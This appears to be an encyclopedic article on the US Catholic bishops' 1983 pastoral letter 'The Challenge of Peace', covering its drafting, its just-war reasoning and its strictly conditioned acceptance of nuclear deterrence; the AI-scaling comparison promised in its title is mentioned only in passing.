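# The US Catholic bishops' conditional acceptance of nuclear deterrence and its comparison with AI scaling

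## Deterrence, just-war principles and earlier Church statements

The US National Conference of Catholic Bishops gave nuclear deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance" in *The Challenge of Peace*, its May 1983 public letter on war and peace. The bishops accepted deterrence for the time being, as a step toward disarmament, but denied that it could serve as a long-term basis for peace.

Deterrence means dissuading an attack by threatening unacceptable damage in return. The United States and the Soviet Union had relied on it for about three decades when the US Catholic bishops had to decide whether Catholics could support a policy that rested on a threat to kill millions of people. The bishops accepted this dangerous practice for now, on the condition that it lead out of the danger. One argument for AI scaling, the building of more capable AI models with more computing power, data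 and research effort, takes much the same form.

### What a pastoral letter is

In a pastoral letter, bishops teach the people in their care, in this case the Catholics of a whole country. The national conference of US Catholic bishops approved this one by a vote of its members. Such a letter ranks well below a text from a pope or a general council. The bishops wrote it for Catholics and for a wider public that they thought could reach the main moral principles by reason, without sharing the faith.

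Some statements in the bishops' letter bind Catholics more strongly than others. In paragraphs 9 and 10, the bishops distinguish three kinds. Some statements restate universal moral principles, such as the ban on attacking civilians, and these bind everyone. Others repeat what popes and the Second Vatican Council (the assembly of the world's bishops that met from 1962 to 1965) had already taught. When the bishops apply a principle to a particular weapon or policy, they make what they call prudential judgments, which rest on facts that can change and that people of good will can read differently. These judgments are "not binding in conscience", though Catholics should weigh them seriously. The bishops give their advice to NATO on the first use of nuclear weapons as an example.

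The verdict on deterrence is hard to assign to just one of these grades. It starts from a statement by John Paul II, but in paragraph 186 the bishops apply it "through our own prudential judgments". A Catholic could therefore reject the bishops' reading of American policy without rejecting Church teaching.

Some critics thought the bishops had blurred this line. J. Brian Benestad, a theologian at the University of Scranton, criticized the second draft in Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order*. He argued that the bishops' condemnation of the nuclear threat depended on a factual belief about where American missiles were aimed, and that if the belief was wrong, the moral judgment might be wrong too. The final text openly distinguishes between kinds of statement, which partly answers his objection. But labelling a judgment doesn't remove its dependence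 on facts, and a judgment that depends on circumstances can also lapse when they change.

Winters (1982), in *Nuclear Deterrence Morality*, surveyed the Catholic bishops' conferences of the NATO countries and found that they disagreed about deterrence. In November 1980 the bishops of England and Wales admitted that they could not yet give "a comprehensive and authoritative judgment" on the deterrent. But in March 1982 the Scottish bishops wrote that if it is immoral to use nuclear weapons, it is immoral to threaten their use.

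### Deterrence around 1980

A deterrent threat works only if the weapons behind it can survive an attack. If one country could destroy the other's missiles on the ground, the vulnerable side would have to fire early in a crisis or lose them. Its opponent would know this, so both would have a reason to strike first. Strategists therefore valued second-strike forces, such as missiles on submarines, which could survive a surprise attack and retaliate. According to Time's *Kissinger's testimony helps concentrate an emerging consensus*, former secretary of state Henry Kissinger made the same point to the Senate in 1979, when he described a major purpose of arms control as preserving each superpower's "capacity to retaliate", which lowers the incentive for surprise attack. In paragraph 163 of the letter, the bishops add that for deterrence to stay stable, neither side should deploy weapons that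 appear suited to a first strike.

Both sides had built far more than a few submarines that could survive an attack. In the early 1980s the United States had about 23,000 nuclear warheads, and later estimates put the Soviet total between 30,000 and 40,000. The arsenals were this large partly because of what planners meant to hit. Countervalue targeting threatens an enemy's cities and economy, and a few hundred large warheads would wreck most of both in any country. Counterforce targeting threatens military forces, such as silos, bomber bases and command posts. The number of counterforce targets has no fixed limit, because every silo the enemy builds adds another. The bishops' advisers told them that the American war plan identified 60 "military" targets in Moscow alone and 40,000 in the whole Soviet Union.

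The bishops saw counterforce targeting as more humane up to a point, because it spares civilians from direct attack. But a force that can destroy the other side's missiles is also suited to striking first, and the bishops warn in paragraph 184 that a purely counterforce strategy could make deterrence "unstable in a crisis and war more likely". Following the moral rule against killing civilians more closely may therefore make it harder to prevent war.

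American nuclear weapons also protected allies, which strategists call extended deterrence. NATO, the military alliance of the United States, Canada and much of Western Europe, faced Soviet conventional forces that most observers thought stronger than its own. It kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first if it began to lose a conventional war, probably starting with "tactical" weapons meant for the battlefield. Some of these were more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. The bishops accepted that NATO's refusal to rule out first use had a deterrent effect, because Soviet commanders could never be sure that a conventional attack would stay conventional. But they saw no situation in which anyone could justly start a nuclear war, even on a small scale.

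Outsiders who wanted to judge such a policy had difficulty finding out what it was. A government has a declaratory policy, which it explains in public, and an action policy, its actual plans for targeting and attack. American declaratory policy changed several times. In the 1950s, under "massive retaliation", the United States threatened an all-out nuclear response to aggression. In the 1960s, under "flexible response", it promised a graduated one. The "countervailing strategy" of 1980 was meant to persuade Soviet leaders that they could not win at any level of fighting. Drawing on work by the strategic analyst Desmond Ball, the bishops concluded in paragraph 165 that action policy had changed much less than these labels suggest.

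Two descriptions of American targeting show how hard it is to separate attacks on military targets from attacks on cities. In *U.S. Foreign Policy*, Peter Gerety (1976), the archbishop of Newark, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the country was ready to use weapons "presently targeted against cities", citing officials' own statements. Seven years later William Clark, President Reagan's national security adviser, assured the bishops that the United States did not target the Soviet civilian population "as such". He said that the weapons threatened Soviet armed forces and war industry, and that the government would not let cities become sanctuaries for them. The two accounts could fit much the same war plan, because sixty warheads aimed at sixty military targets in Moscow would destroy most of the city.

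### Discrimination, proportionality and double effect

The bishops judged all this by the just-war tradition, which presumes against war and sets conditions for overriding that presumption. These include a just cause, a decision by legitimate authority, a reasonable chance of success and the exhaustion of peaceful alternatives. Two other principles, which were central to the nuclear debate, limit how a country fights once it is at war.

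**Discrimination** forbids any intentional attack on civilians. Firing a missile at the residential districts of Leningrad to break Soviet morale would violate it, whatever the military gain. In paragraph 148 of the letter, the bishops apply the rule even to retaliation against enemy cities after the enemy has destroyed American ones.

**Proportionality** requires that the harm an attack does, including unintended harm, not exceed the good the attacker can reasonably expect from it. A strike on missile silos can pass the test of discrimination because it is aimed at soldiers and machines, but it still fails the test of proportionality if its fallout would kill several million people downwind.

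**Double effect** is the rule that separates intended harm from harm that one merely foresees. In its usual form, it permits an act with both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold: the act is not wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is weighty enough to justify the bad. For example, someone who attacks a submarine base beside a small town may foresee residents' deaths without intending them, since the attack would serve its purpose just as well if the town were empty. The remaining question is whether the deaths are too many. Double effect does not permit bombing a city to terrify a government into surrender, because the residents' deaths are the means of forcing the surrender.

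Readers of the letter disagree about whether the principle of double effect could justify a nuclear strike. Nebel and Giudetti, in *Introduction to Texts of the Catholic Church Regarding Nuclear Deterrence*, read the bishops as holding that the distinction between intended and unintended killing does not apply to nuclear strikes, because mass civilian deaths from such weapons cannot be wholly unintentional. Paragraphs 180 to 182 of the letter support a narrower reading. There the bishops keep the category of "indirect" killing and say that it raises a different moral question, which proportionality must settle. A strike on industrial targets inside a populated area could then be wrong as disproportionate "even though not intentionally indiscriminate". The difference matters for the argument about deterrence because the narrower reading leaves room in principle for some strike on an isolated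 military target that violates neither discrimination nor proportionality. The bishops doubted that a nuclear war would stay that small, and they firmly rejected excusing the killing of a million people as "unintentional" because they lived near a military target.

Applying these rules to deterrence raises a question that the bishops state in paragraph 137: "May a nation threaten what it may never do?" They also ask whether a nation may possess what it may never use, and who takes part in the threat, whether officials, soldiers, or the citizens the threat is supposed to defend.

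Catholic moral teaching holds that destroying a city is always wrong. It also holds, as Time's *Bishops and the Bomb* summarised it, that intending an evil act is as wrong as committing it. A deterrent works only if the adversary believes the threat, and the most reliable way to make a threat believable is to mean it, which involves intending to destroy the city if the other side attacks. If that conditional intention is wrong even when the attack never comes, then a deterrent that depends on it is wrong even while it succeeds. Anyone who wants to keep the deterrent has to reject some step in this argument. They could hold that some nuclear uses are legitimate and threaten only those, that a country can deter by bluffing, or that the mere existence of the weapons deters without any threat. Before 1980, the Church tried several of these answers in its statements without quite settling on any.

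### Church statements, 1963 to 1979

John XXIII published the encyclical *Pacem in Terris* (Peace on Earth) in April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis. He rejected the common belief that peace depends on an equal balance of armaments and held that true peace rests on mutual trust. He called for both sides to cut their stockpiles equally and simultaneously, and wrote that nuclear weapons "must be banned". He also acknowledged that governments built these weapons to deter aggression rather than to commit it. Nebel and Giudetti see this as a first recognition that possessing a weapon to deter may differ morally from possessing it to use, though they warn against relying much on a passing remark.

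In December 1965, the Second Vatican Council issued *Gaudium et Spes*, its Pastoral Constitution on the Church in the Modern World, which declared that any act of war aimed indiscriminately at destroying entire cities "is a crime against God and man himself". The council observed that many people regarded weapons stockpiles as the most effective way to keep "peace of a sort", but it denied that an arms race was a safe way to keep a real peace. As the American bishops later put it, the council made no "specific moral judgment on deterrence".

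The Holy See, the Church's central government, spoke more sharply about the arms race than about deterrence. In a 1976 statement to the United Nations it condemned the race as a danger, as "an act of aggression against the poor", and as a folly that does not provide the security it is meant to. Part of the objection was that money spent on warheads could not be spent on relieving poverty. Paul VI developed the strategic objection in 1978 in the *Message of His Holiness Paul VI to the First Special Session* of the UN General Assembly on disarmament. He wrote that the logic of a balance of power drives each adversary "to seek to ensure a certain margin of superiority", for fear of falling behind. John Paul II (1982) quoted the passage when he gave his own judgment on deterrence to the UN. If Paul VI was right, arsenals held in a balance of terror tend to grow even while diplomats negotiate,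 and anyone who accepts the balance as a temporary measure has to take that growth into account.

The idea of conditional acceptance was circulating in the United States well before 1983. In his Senate testimony of January 1976, Gerety drew three principles from the council: using nuclear weapons against cities is forbidden; possessing them to deter might be justified as "the lesser of two evils"; and deterrence remains doubtful unless governments treat it as an "interim expedient" and make extraordinary efforts to negotiate limits and reductions. Only the prohibition is plainly in the council's text. Gerety acknowledged that the council had not directly judged deterrence, so the other two principles are better read as his extension of its reasoning than as its teaching.

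Applying the test, Gerety told the senators that the results of arms limitation so far were "not strikingly successful" and that the superpowers had agreed on levels higher than what either then possessed. He asked whether a smaller deterrent might protect the country just as well, and whether some unilateral reduction would be unreasonably dangerous. He was also uneasy about counterforce plans and battlefield weapons because they weakened the barrier between having nuclear weapons and using them.

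In November of the same year, the whole National Conference of Catholic Bishops went further on one point in *To Live in Christ Jesus* (1976), a pastoral letter on the moral life in general with only a few sentences on nuclear weapons. The bishops declared it wrong to attack civilian populations or to threaten to attack them "as part of a strategy of deterrence". This ruled out threats against cities, even if they were bluffs. If Gerety had described American targeting correctly ten months earlier, the bishops were condemning US policy at the time. Yet they did not call possession wrong. They asked governments to bring the weapons under firmer control, reduce them step by step and finally remove them.

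Cardinal John Krol, the archbishop of Philadelphia, tried to reconcile these positions in September 1979, when he supported ratification of SALT II before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had signed the treaty, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, in Vienna on 18 June. NZPA-Reuter's *S.A.L.T. fight starts* reported that it needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate. According to Winters, the conference's Administrative Board had agreed on the position Krol presented.

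Krol condemned both the use of strategic nuclear weapons and the "declared intent" to use them that American deterrence involved. He was willing to tolerate possession as the lesser evil while negotiations offered a real hope of reductions and eventually of "the phasing out altogether of nuclear deterrence". If that hope disappeared, he warned, the Church's attitude "would almost certainly have to shift" to outright condemnation of possessing such weapons as well as using them. In Crisis Magazine's *The Phenomenon of Rhetoric*, Phyllis Zagano pointed out that the second draft of the 1983 letter quoted this sentence without the word "almost", making a strong prediction close to an automatic rule. Paragraph 170 of the final letter, which describes Krol's testimony, quotes his demand for "meaningful and continuing reductions in nuclear stockpiles" but omits the warning.

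Benestad objected in Crisis Magazine that Gerety appeared to allow a deterrent aimed at cities as long as the United States never intended to fire it, but didn't address the constant deception this policy would require. Soviet leaders would have to keep believing in a willingness that American leaders did not have. Krol's version is open to the same objection. Winters reports a partial reply from the bishops who followed Krol, that the arsenal steadies relations between the superpowers simply by existing, "even without the threat to utilize it". This is harder to believe of missiles on alert, with crews trained to launch them and a war plan that assigns each one a target, than of weapons in storage.

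Cardinal Krol chose the verb "tolerate" deliberately. When John Paul II later called deterrence "morally acceptable" under conditions, Krol suggested that "tolerable" would be more precise, since to tolerate something is to put up with it for the sake of a greater good. On that view, the bishops had postponed condemning deterrence because of progress in negotiations, but had not approved it. However, Krol did not specify when reductions had to begin, how much hope was enough, or who would announce that hope had gone.

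The Senate never voted on SALT II. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and the next month Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside.

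## How the letter was drafted, 1980 to 1983

In November 1980, ten months after Carter shelved SALT II, the bishops' conference set up a committee to write a pastoral letter on war and peace. Most bishops still tentatively held Krol's view that the deterrent was tolerable while negotiations offered hope of removing it. Winters, writing while the committee's first draft was circulating, described a smaller group that thought this view too lenient. Raymond Hunthausen, the archbishop of Seattle, was withholding half of his federal income tax to protest nuclear weapons. Leroy Matthiesen, the bishop of Amarillo, Texas, had urged Catholics at a local weapons plant to consider resigning.

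### The committee and its witnesses

Joseph Bernardin, then archbishop of Cincinnati and soon after of Chicago, chaired the five-member committee. Thomas Gumbleton of Detroit was the first bishop president of Pax Christi USA (Fahey 2022), a Catholic peace group with many pacifist members. John O'Connor had been the US Navy's chief of chaplains and was helping to run the church's ministry to the armed forces. The other two members were George Fulcher of Columbus and Daniel Reilly of Norwich, Connecticut. J. Bryan Hehir, the priest who directed the bishops' office for international justice and peace, ran the staff work with Edward Doherty, an adviser on political and military affairs. Bruce Russett, a political scientist at Yale, was the main consultant.

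Between July 1981 and July 1982 the committee held fourteen meetings. It heard two former defence secretaries, Harold Brown and James Schlesinger, and the arms control advocate Herbert Scoville. The ethicists included Paul Ramsey, Ralph Potter and Winters himself, and Gene Sharp spoke as an expert on non-violent resistance. Members of the Reagan administration, including the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, appeared near the end.

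Zagano complained in Crisis Magazine that seven former officials had outweighed four serving ones, and that the former officials were predictably hostile to the administration. The second complaint is hard to accept in the case of Schlesinger, who had promoted plans for limited nuclear strikes as defence secretary. She makes a better point about the evidence for a central claim, that a nuclear exchange would almost certainly escape control. The committee cited its witnesses' testimony for this, but the footnote listed published works by seven authors, only two of whom had testified.

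### The first draft and the pope's message

Bernardin sent the first draft, "God's Hope in a Time of Fear", to all the US bishops on 16 June 1982, and also to the Holy See and several foreign bishops' conferences. His covering letter is in a Reagan Library folder of National Security Council papers titled *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze*. In it, he explained that the committee had written a text with Russett's help, gone through it word by word for three days, and rewritten it. The committee set out what it called "at most a marginally justifiable deterrent policy" and said that this policy was "at odds with elements" of American policy.

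The draft is dated 11 June 1982, the day Cardinal Agostino Casaroli, the Vatican's secretary of state, read a message from the pope at the UN special session on disarmament. The committee had therefore probably finished its text without the sentence from that message that the final letter would rely on. Few people noticed the sentence. According to Crisis Magazine's *The Pope, the Press, and Nuclear Deterrence*, Casaroli spoke in French to an almost empty press gallery, the main American newspapers ignored the speech, and several English translations circulated, one of which used "dissuasion" for "deterrence".

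John Paul II (1982), in *Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly*, wrote that deterrence "may still be judged morally acceptable", but he limited this approval in the same sentence. The judgment applied to "current conditions". Deterrence had to be "based on balance", which ruled out seeking superiority, and he accepted it "certainly not as an end in itself" but as a step toward progressive disarmament. He added that nobody should be satisfied with "this minimum", which always carried a real danger of explosion.

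In the rest of the message, he called negotiation the only realistic response to the threat of war, and wanted reductions that were "balanced, simultaneous and internationally controlled". He said the talks had to cover conventional weapons, which took 80 percent of arms spending, and technical improvements to weapons as well as their numbers. His distant goal was total disarmament, mutual and verified. But he set no date or minimum reduction and, unlike Krol in 1979, didn't say what the Church would conclude if the talks failed.

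Winters (1984), in *After Tension, Detente*, thought that the pope had apparently ruled out unilateral nuclear disarmament and left most other questions open. John Paul II did not say whether a government may intend to use its arsenal in order to deter, or even threaten to use it. Winters added that the pope did not specify nuclear deterrence, since the sentence would fit deterrence by conventional forces equally well. This point seems strained, because earlier in the message the pope equates deterrence with the "balance of terror". Winters doubted that the pope's vagueness was an oversight. The pope's silence about intention let bishops who disagreed about nuclear threats all quote the same sentence.

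The pope's word "step" is also ambiguous. A deterrent might count as a step toward disarmament because the government that keeps it sincerely wants reductions, or only if reductions follow.

### The administration's letters

The White House got the first draft indirectly. O'Connor had offered copies to the board of a new Catholic peace centre in New York. One board member, the former ambassador Clare Boothe Luce, asked William Clark, the national security adviser, for his comments. Clark's staff drafted a reply at the end of July 1982. While doing so, they learned that the bishops had themselves sent the text to the State Department, the Pentagon and the arms control agency.

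Clark complained that the committee had not mentioned American arms control proposals, which included a one-third cut in ballistic missile warheads and the elimination of land-based intermediate-range missiles. He also argued that it had misunderstood American targeting, which he said threatened Soviet leaders' political control and military power but not civilians "as such". He conceded that a general nuclear war would still kill a great many people. Given this targeting policy, he found the committee's position "remarkably consistent with current U.S. policy", apart from its opposition to using nuclear weapons first. He thought a pledge not to use them first might persuade Soviet leaders that Western Europe was open to conventional attack.

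The officials were sometimes careless with facts too. When Weinberger wrote to the committee in September, he described the American proposals as a one-third cut in strategic missiles and the removal of intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Zagano pointed out that the United States had proposed more than that, to cut strategic missiles by about half and to remove all intermediate-range missiles, wherever they were based.

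### The second draft

The committee's second draft, published in October 1982, was harsher on deterrence than Clark had hoped. Crisis Magazine's *The Morality of Deterrence* quotes the main passages. The committee repeated Krol's condemnation of both the use of strategic nuclear weapons and the declared intent to use them. It doubted that the deterrent had prevented nuclear war but did not dismiss the possibility. It found the American posture "clearly unsatisfactory" morally, but thought any use of the weapons "would be a greater evil". The committee therefore tolerated deterrence, and explained that the "lack of unequivocal condemnation" was only meant to acknowledge the part deterrence played in preventing nuclear use.

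The committee was still following Krol's reasoning, and the moral theologian Germain Grisez identified a weakness in it. In Catholic moral theology, one tolerates an evil that other people do. If the deterrent involves a wrongful intention, the country that keeps it is doing the wrong itself, and calling this "toleration" merely excuses it. In Crisis Magazine, Benestad objected that the committee called deterrence a "sinful situation" and cited John Paul II in support, though the pope had called it acceptable and never said it was wrong. Benestad thought the bishops should at least admit that they differed from the pope.

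The conditions changed less than the verdict did. In the second draft, the committee already included recognisable versions of the final letter's three tests. It required that deterrence go no further than preventing nuclear use, that the country be content with "sufficiency to deter" and not seek superiority, and that it judge new weapons by whether they made arms control more likely.

Critics attacked the conditions from two sides. *The Morality of Deterrence* pointed out that if American deterrence was tolerable only while negotiations continued, Soviet leaders could make it intolerable by walking out. The bishops could have answered that a country is responsible only for its own efforts, but a country could then meet the condition for decades without giving up a single warhead. Colin Gray, a nuclear strategist, agreed with the bishops that the United States should never target civilians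 or retaliate against cities. But in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Catholic Bishops* (Gray, 1983), he thought that no great power would ever agree to anything close to total nuclear disarmament. Since the bishops wanted to leave a system that worked, however dangerously, he put "the burden of proof" on them to show how the transition would happen. He complained that they hadn't tried to explain why arms control would succeed where it had failed before.

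Nearly three hundred bishops debated the draft in Washington in November. Christianity Today's *The Bishops Debate the Bomb* (1982) reported that support for its general thrust was overwhelming, but that Archbishop Philip Hannan of New Orleans wanted to scrap it and issue statements by John Paul II instead. During the meeting Clark sent a seven-page letter that again accused the committee of "fundamental misreadings" of American policy. Cardinal Terence Cooke of New York warned that the draft could seriously divide the Church and the nation. The bishops had hoped to vote that month but put the decision off until May.

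### The Vatican meeting

On 18 and 19 January 1983, Bernardin and other American representatives met bishops from France, West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands at the Vatican. *Catholic bishops end their N-summit* (The Press, 1983) quoted a Vatican official who said the English and Scottish bishops were closest to the Americans, while the French and West Germans were more "middle-of-the-road". Bernardin said afterwards that everyone agreed on the Church's principles and that any differences came from applying them "to concrete reality", according to *Bishops end Vatican talks on A-arms pastoral letter* (The Christian Science Monitor).

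The West Germans faced a Soviet army on their border. In Crisis Magazine's *A Letter from Germany to U.S. Bishops*, some Germans accused the Americans of adopting an old Soviet demand by opposing first use, and feared that West Germany would lose its faith in American protection. Cardinal Joseph Höffner, who chaired the German bishops' conference, had objected that Christians could legitimately disagree about the best way to disarm or to secure peace, and that the Church could not present one view as the only Christian option. The French and German bishops published their own letters later that year, and were more willing than the Americans to accept nuclear threats.

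Bernardin told reporters that he expected no serious changes. He thought the committee might affirm the right of self-defence more clearly and say more about relations between the superpowers. According to Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say "No" to Nuclear Arms*, the pope also recommended that the committee separate authoritative teaching from its practical application and note that the Soviet Union did not accept the Church's moral authority.

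### The third draft and who changed it

The third draft, which the committee released on 6 April 1983, contained more changes than Bernardin had predicted. The committee now gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance", based on the pope's sentence, where it had earlier described deterrence as a wrong that it tolerated. It also distinguished binding principles from prudential judgments and was more critical of the Soviet Union. It called for agreements to "curb" new nuclear weapons systems, which could still allow new missiles in smaller numbers. The committee had earlier wanted to "halt" such systems, using the language of the nuclear freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons.

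The administration was delighted and said the committee now "explicitly endorses" many aims of American defence policy. NC News, the Catholic news service, reported that Bernardin and Archbishop John Roach, the conference's president, publicly rejected this. But Bernardin had also given the claim some support. Heard (1983), in *Catholic Teachers Urged To Address Nuclear-War Issues*, reported that he said the committee had made the text more "flexible" in line with the views of some conservative clergy and the administration.

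Hehir said Washington had much less influence. He complained in The Harvard Crimson's *Bishops' Letter Author Claims Clergy Shift* that the administration was getting credit for "many changes it had nothing to do with". He said Clark's letters had led to two additions: a mention of the American commitment to avoid attacking population centres and a reference to the government's arms control proposals. Christianity Today listed the same two.

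Hehir was probably right about the number of changes, but the first addition mattered more than its length suggests. The second draft's condemnation of declared intent made most sense if that intent was to destroy cities. Clark supplied the government's denial of this intent, and printing it made the bishops' acceptance of deterrence easier to defend. They could still condemn any intention to kill civilians, as they do in paragraph 178 of the final letter, without concluding that American policy included one. The damage that strikes on military targets would do to cities then became mainly a question of proportionality.

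The new verdict itself more likely came from Rome. The committee quoted John Paul II in October but still called deterrence sinful, and it adopted his language of acceptance only after the January meeting. This timing suggests Rome's influence, but no published instruction from the pope required the change, and American bishops had also been asking for revisions since November. Still, the bishops' conference cited the pope as its authority and could hardly go on condemning what he had called acceptable, particularly after critics pointed out the mismatch.

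All this softened only parts of the letter. The committee made its judgment on deterrence milder and dropped Krol's warning. But it still opposed any attack on civilians, and it still opposed first use, despite hard lobbying by the administration. John Paul II had attached one general purpose to deterrence, while the American bishops kept specific tests that a government could fail.

### "Halt" restored, and the vote

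The bishops met in Chicago in early May to amend and vote on the text. Bishop James Malone, the conference's vice-president, wanted to restore "halt" because he argued that the word set the tone for the rest of the letter. Crisis Magazine's *The Bishops' Pastoral* describes the dispute between "halters" and "curbers" as almost comical and suggests that its real purpose was to help a freeze resolution that was struggling in the House of Representatives. The bishops sided with Malone, reversing the most visible concession to the administration.

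On 3 May they adopted the letter by 238 votes to 9. President Reagan said that he had not read it but had seen many points of agreement, according to Associated Press' *Reagan seems at peace with bishops' letter* (1983). Hannan, who had served as a paratroop chaplain in the Second World War, said that he would preach against it. He had protested during the debate that by the bishops' arguments "we would never have attacked German cities". The just-war rule against attacking civilians would indeed have forbidden those attacks. The majority was less united than the count suggests, since some bishops voted for the letter despite saying that it did not go far enough.

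## What the 1983 letter accepted and on what conditions

The bishops give their judgments on nuclear weapons in paragraphs 142 to 199 of the letter they adopted in Chicago. They discuss use before deterrence, because whether a country may threaten an act depends partly on whether it may carry it out.

### Three judgments on use

In its strictest judgment, the National Conference of Catholic Bishops forbids the use of nuclear weapons "or other instruments of mass slaughter" to destroy population centres or other mainly civilian targets (paragraph 147). The rule therefore also covers conventional bombing, and the bishops allow no exception for retaliation. They add in paragraph 148 that no Christian may carry out orders deliberately aimed at killing non-combatants, so the duty falls on the missile crew as well as the president.

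The bishops also reject starting a nuclear war, "on however restricted a scale" (paragraph 150), but for a different reason. A single small warhead fired at a tank column in open country might kill few civilians, but the bishops object to what would probably follow. Expert witnesses told them that commanders in battle would probably lose strict control, fire more and more weapons, and go beyond military targets. In note 61 they quote Harold Brown, who wrote while defence secretary that "the odds are high" that both sides would lose control. They conclude in paragraph 152 that the danger of escalation makes any first use unjustifiable.

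The bishops condemned the first use of nuclear weapons immediately but gave NATO time to give up the threat of it. The alliance relied on that threat to deter a Soviet conventional attack, and the bishops accepted that building an alternative defence would take years. In paragraph 156 they urge NATO to "move rapidly" toward a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, while it strengthens its other defences. In paragraph 216 they reluctantly concede that this might mean spending more on conventional forces.

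The bishops were less categorical about a limited nuclear exchange, in which a country hit by a nuclear attack responds with a few weapons against military targets. In paragraph 158 they acknowledged that the policy debate was inconclusive and raised six questions. Four were about control. They asked whether leaders would know enough about what was happening, whether leaders could make extremely precise decisions under stress with little time and fragmentary information, whether commanders could keep to discriminate targeting amid the destruction, and what would rule out computer errors, given the accidents that happen in peacetime. The other two were about the harm even a limited war might do: whether casualties would still run into the millions, and how far radiation, famine and economic collapse would spread. On this harm, the bishops had already cited the Pontifical Academy of Sciences,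 the Vatican's scientific body, which found that an attack on military facilities alone would devastate a whole country because the facilities are so widely scattered.

The bishops say in paragraph 159 that they will remain "highly skeptical" until someone answers these six questions satisfactorily. They put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks a nuclear war can stay limited, and they doubt that such a war could offer the reasonable hope of success that just-war teaching requires. This falls slightly short of a prohibition, but the bishops plainly didn't expect any government to answer all six.

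### From targeting to proportionality

In paragraph 177, the bishops name two factual questions they needed to answer to judge American deterrence: what the weapons were aimed at, and whether plans for fighting a nuclear war made such a war less likely.

In paragraph 178 the bishops state the principle that governs targeting: nobody may intend to kill the innocent as part of a strategy of deterrence. They then cite the government's assurances in Clark's letter of January 1983 and in the annual report to Congress, where Defence Secretary Weinberger wrote that the weapons could never "be used deliberately for the purpose of destroying populations". The bishops couldn't check these assurances against the war plan, which was secret. They write in paragraph 179 that the statements meet the test of discrimination "in principle at least".

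The assurances left a second problem, because strikes on military targets could also kill very large numbers of people. The bishops cited 60 "military" targets in Moscow and 40,000 in the Soviet Union, figures that came from published work by Solly Zuckerman, Desmond Ball and Thomas Powers. The United States could not have struck all 40,000, since *Modernizing U.S. Strategic Offensive Forces* (Cavaiola and Dombey, 1983), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, put the number of American strategic warheads at 8,800. The larger figure is better read as a list from which planners could choose, but it still shows how broadly they understood the word "military". Administration officials also told the bishops that they were prepared to retaliate massively if necessary. They agreed that even if a substantial exchange were confined to military targets, the number of deaths might be "almost indistinguishable"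 from the toll of deliberate attacks on cities.

If the government was telling the truth, its planners did not aim at civilians, and the rule of discrimination could not condemn their plans. Yet nearly as many civilians would die as if they had been targets. The bishops therefore turn to proportionality in paragraphs 180 to 182, because it takes account of unintended deaths. They write in paragraph 181 that even an honest effort to avoid striking civilians directly does not by itself make a policy moral.

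The change of rule let the bishops reject the most destructive parts of the war plan without rejecting the whole deterrent. A strike either aims at civilians or it doesn't, but proportionality is a matter of degree, and the bishops acknowledged that people would weigh it differently. They named no number of deaths at which a strike becomes disproportionate, though they were sure that a million was too many.

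The bishops warned in paragraph 183 that more accurate missiles would not necessarily help, because leaders might use "discriminating" weapons more readily, and many such weapons together would kill very large numbers of civilians. They had a similar worry about some strategists' argument that the ability to fight a nuclear war made the deterrent more credible. They replied in paragraphs 184 and 185 that this encouraged the belief that nuclear war could be kept within rational limits, and that they did not want to legitimise any extension of deterrence beyond preventing nuclear use.

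### The verdict and the three tests

In paragraph 174 of the 1983 letter, the bishops read John Paul II's 1982 message as concerned with both the danger of nuclear war and the freedom and independence of nations, including small ones that a stronger power might threaten. Deterrence through a balance of forces, with neither side superior, could address both concerns. The bishops give deterrence their "strictly conditioned moral acceptance" in paragraph 186, but add that they cannot consider it "adequate as a long-term basis for peace".

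In paragraph 188 they turn the conditions into three tests:

1. Deterrence exists only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons. Plans for long periods of repeated nuclear strikes, or for "prevailing" in a nuclear war, are unacceptable.
2. Sufficiency is enough. A country may keep what it needs to deter an attack but must not seek superiority.
3. Deterrence should be a step toward progressive disarmament. The government must judge each new weapon or change of doctrine by whether it makes further steps more or less likely.

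The bishops worded these tests largely for new proposals. They say in paragraph 187 that the public must keep scrutinising what the government "proposes to do with the deterrent". A government that proposed no new weapons or doctrine could claim to satisfy much of paragraph 188 while keeping every warhead it had. The bishops deal with existing arsenals mainly in their recommendations, where they treat sufficiency as a reason for cuts.

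In paragraph 190, the bishops begin by listing three things they oppose. The first is any new weapon that is vulnerable to attack but has a "prompt hard-target kill" capability, meaning it can quickly destroy missile silos and other structures built to withstand a nuclear blast. They apply this objection to Soviet weapons as well. The second is planning for a nuclear war-fighting capability that goes beyond deterrence. The third is any proposal that would lower the threshold for nuclear use or blur the line between nuclear and conventional weapons.

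In paragraph 191 they make six recommendations:

1. Immediate agreements between the superpowers, which each could verify, to stop testing, building and deploying new nuclear weapons systems.
2. Deep negotiated cuts in both arsenals, especially in destabilising weapons.
3. An early treaty banning all nuclear tests.
4. The removal by all sides of short-range nuclear weapons, because they add more danger than deterrence.
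5. The removal of nuclear weapons from areas that an enemy might overrun early in a war, where commanders would have to decide quickly whether to fire them or lose them.
6. Stronger command and control, to prevent accidental or unauthorised use.

The United States could carry out only the last of these fully without Soviet cooperation. It could withdraw its own short-range weapons, for instance, but not the Soviet ones. In paragraph 205, the bishops tried to reduce this dependence by proposing "independent initiatives", in which the United States would take a limited step for a fixed period and drop it if the Soviet Union did not respond. In their example, President Kennedy announced in 1963 that the United States would stop nuclear testing, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed a limited test ban the next month.

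### Which judgments bind Catholics

The bishops described grades of authority in paragraphs 9 and 10 but did not assign one to every judgment, so the table gives the most natural reading.

| Judgment | Paragraphs | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Never intentionally attack civilians, even in retaliation | 147–148, 178 | Binding moral principle |
| Never do disproportionate harm | 144, 160, 181 | Binding principle, though its application to a particular strike is prudential |
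| Deterrence may be acceptable as a step toward disarmament | 173 | Papal teaching, which the bishops repeat |
| Never start a nuclear war | 150–156 | Prudential judgment |
| American deterrence is acceptable under strict conditions | 186 | Prudential judgment applying the pope's teaching |
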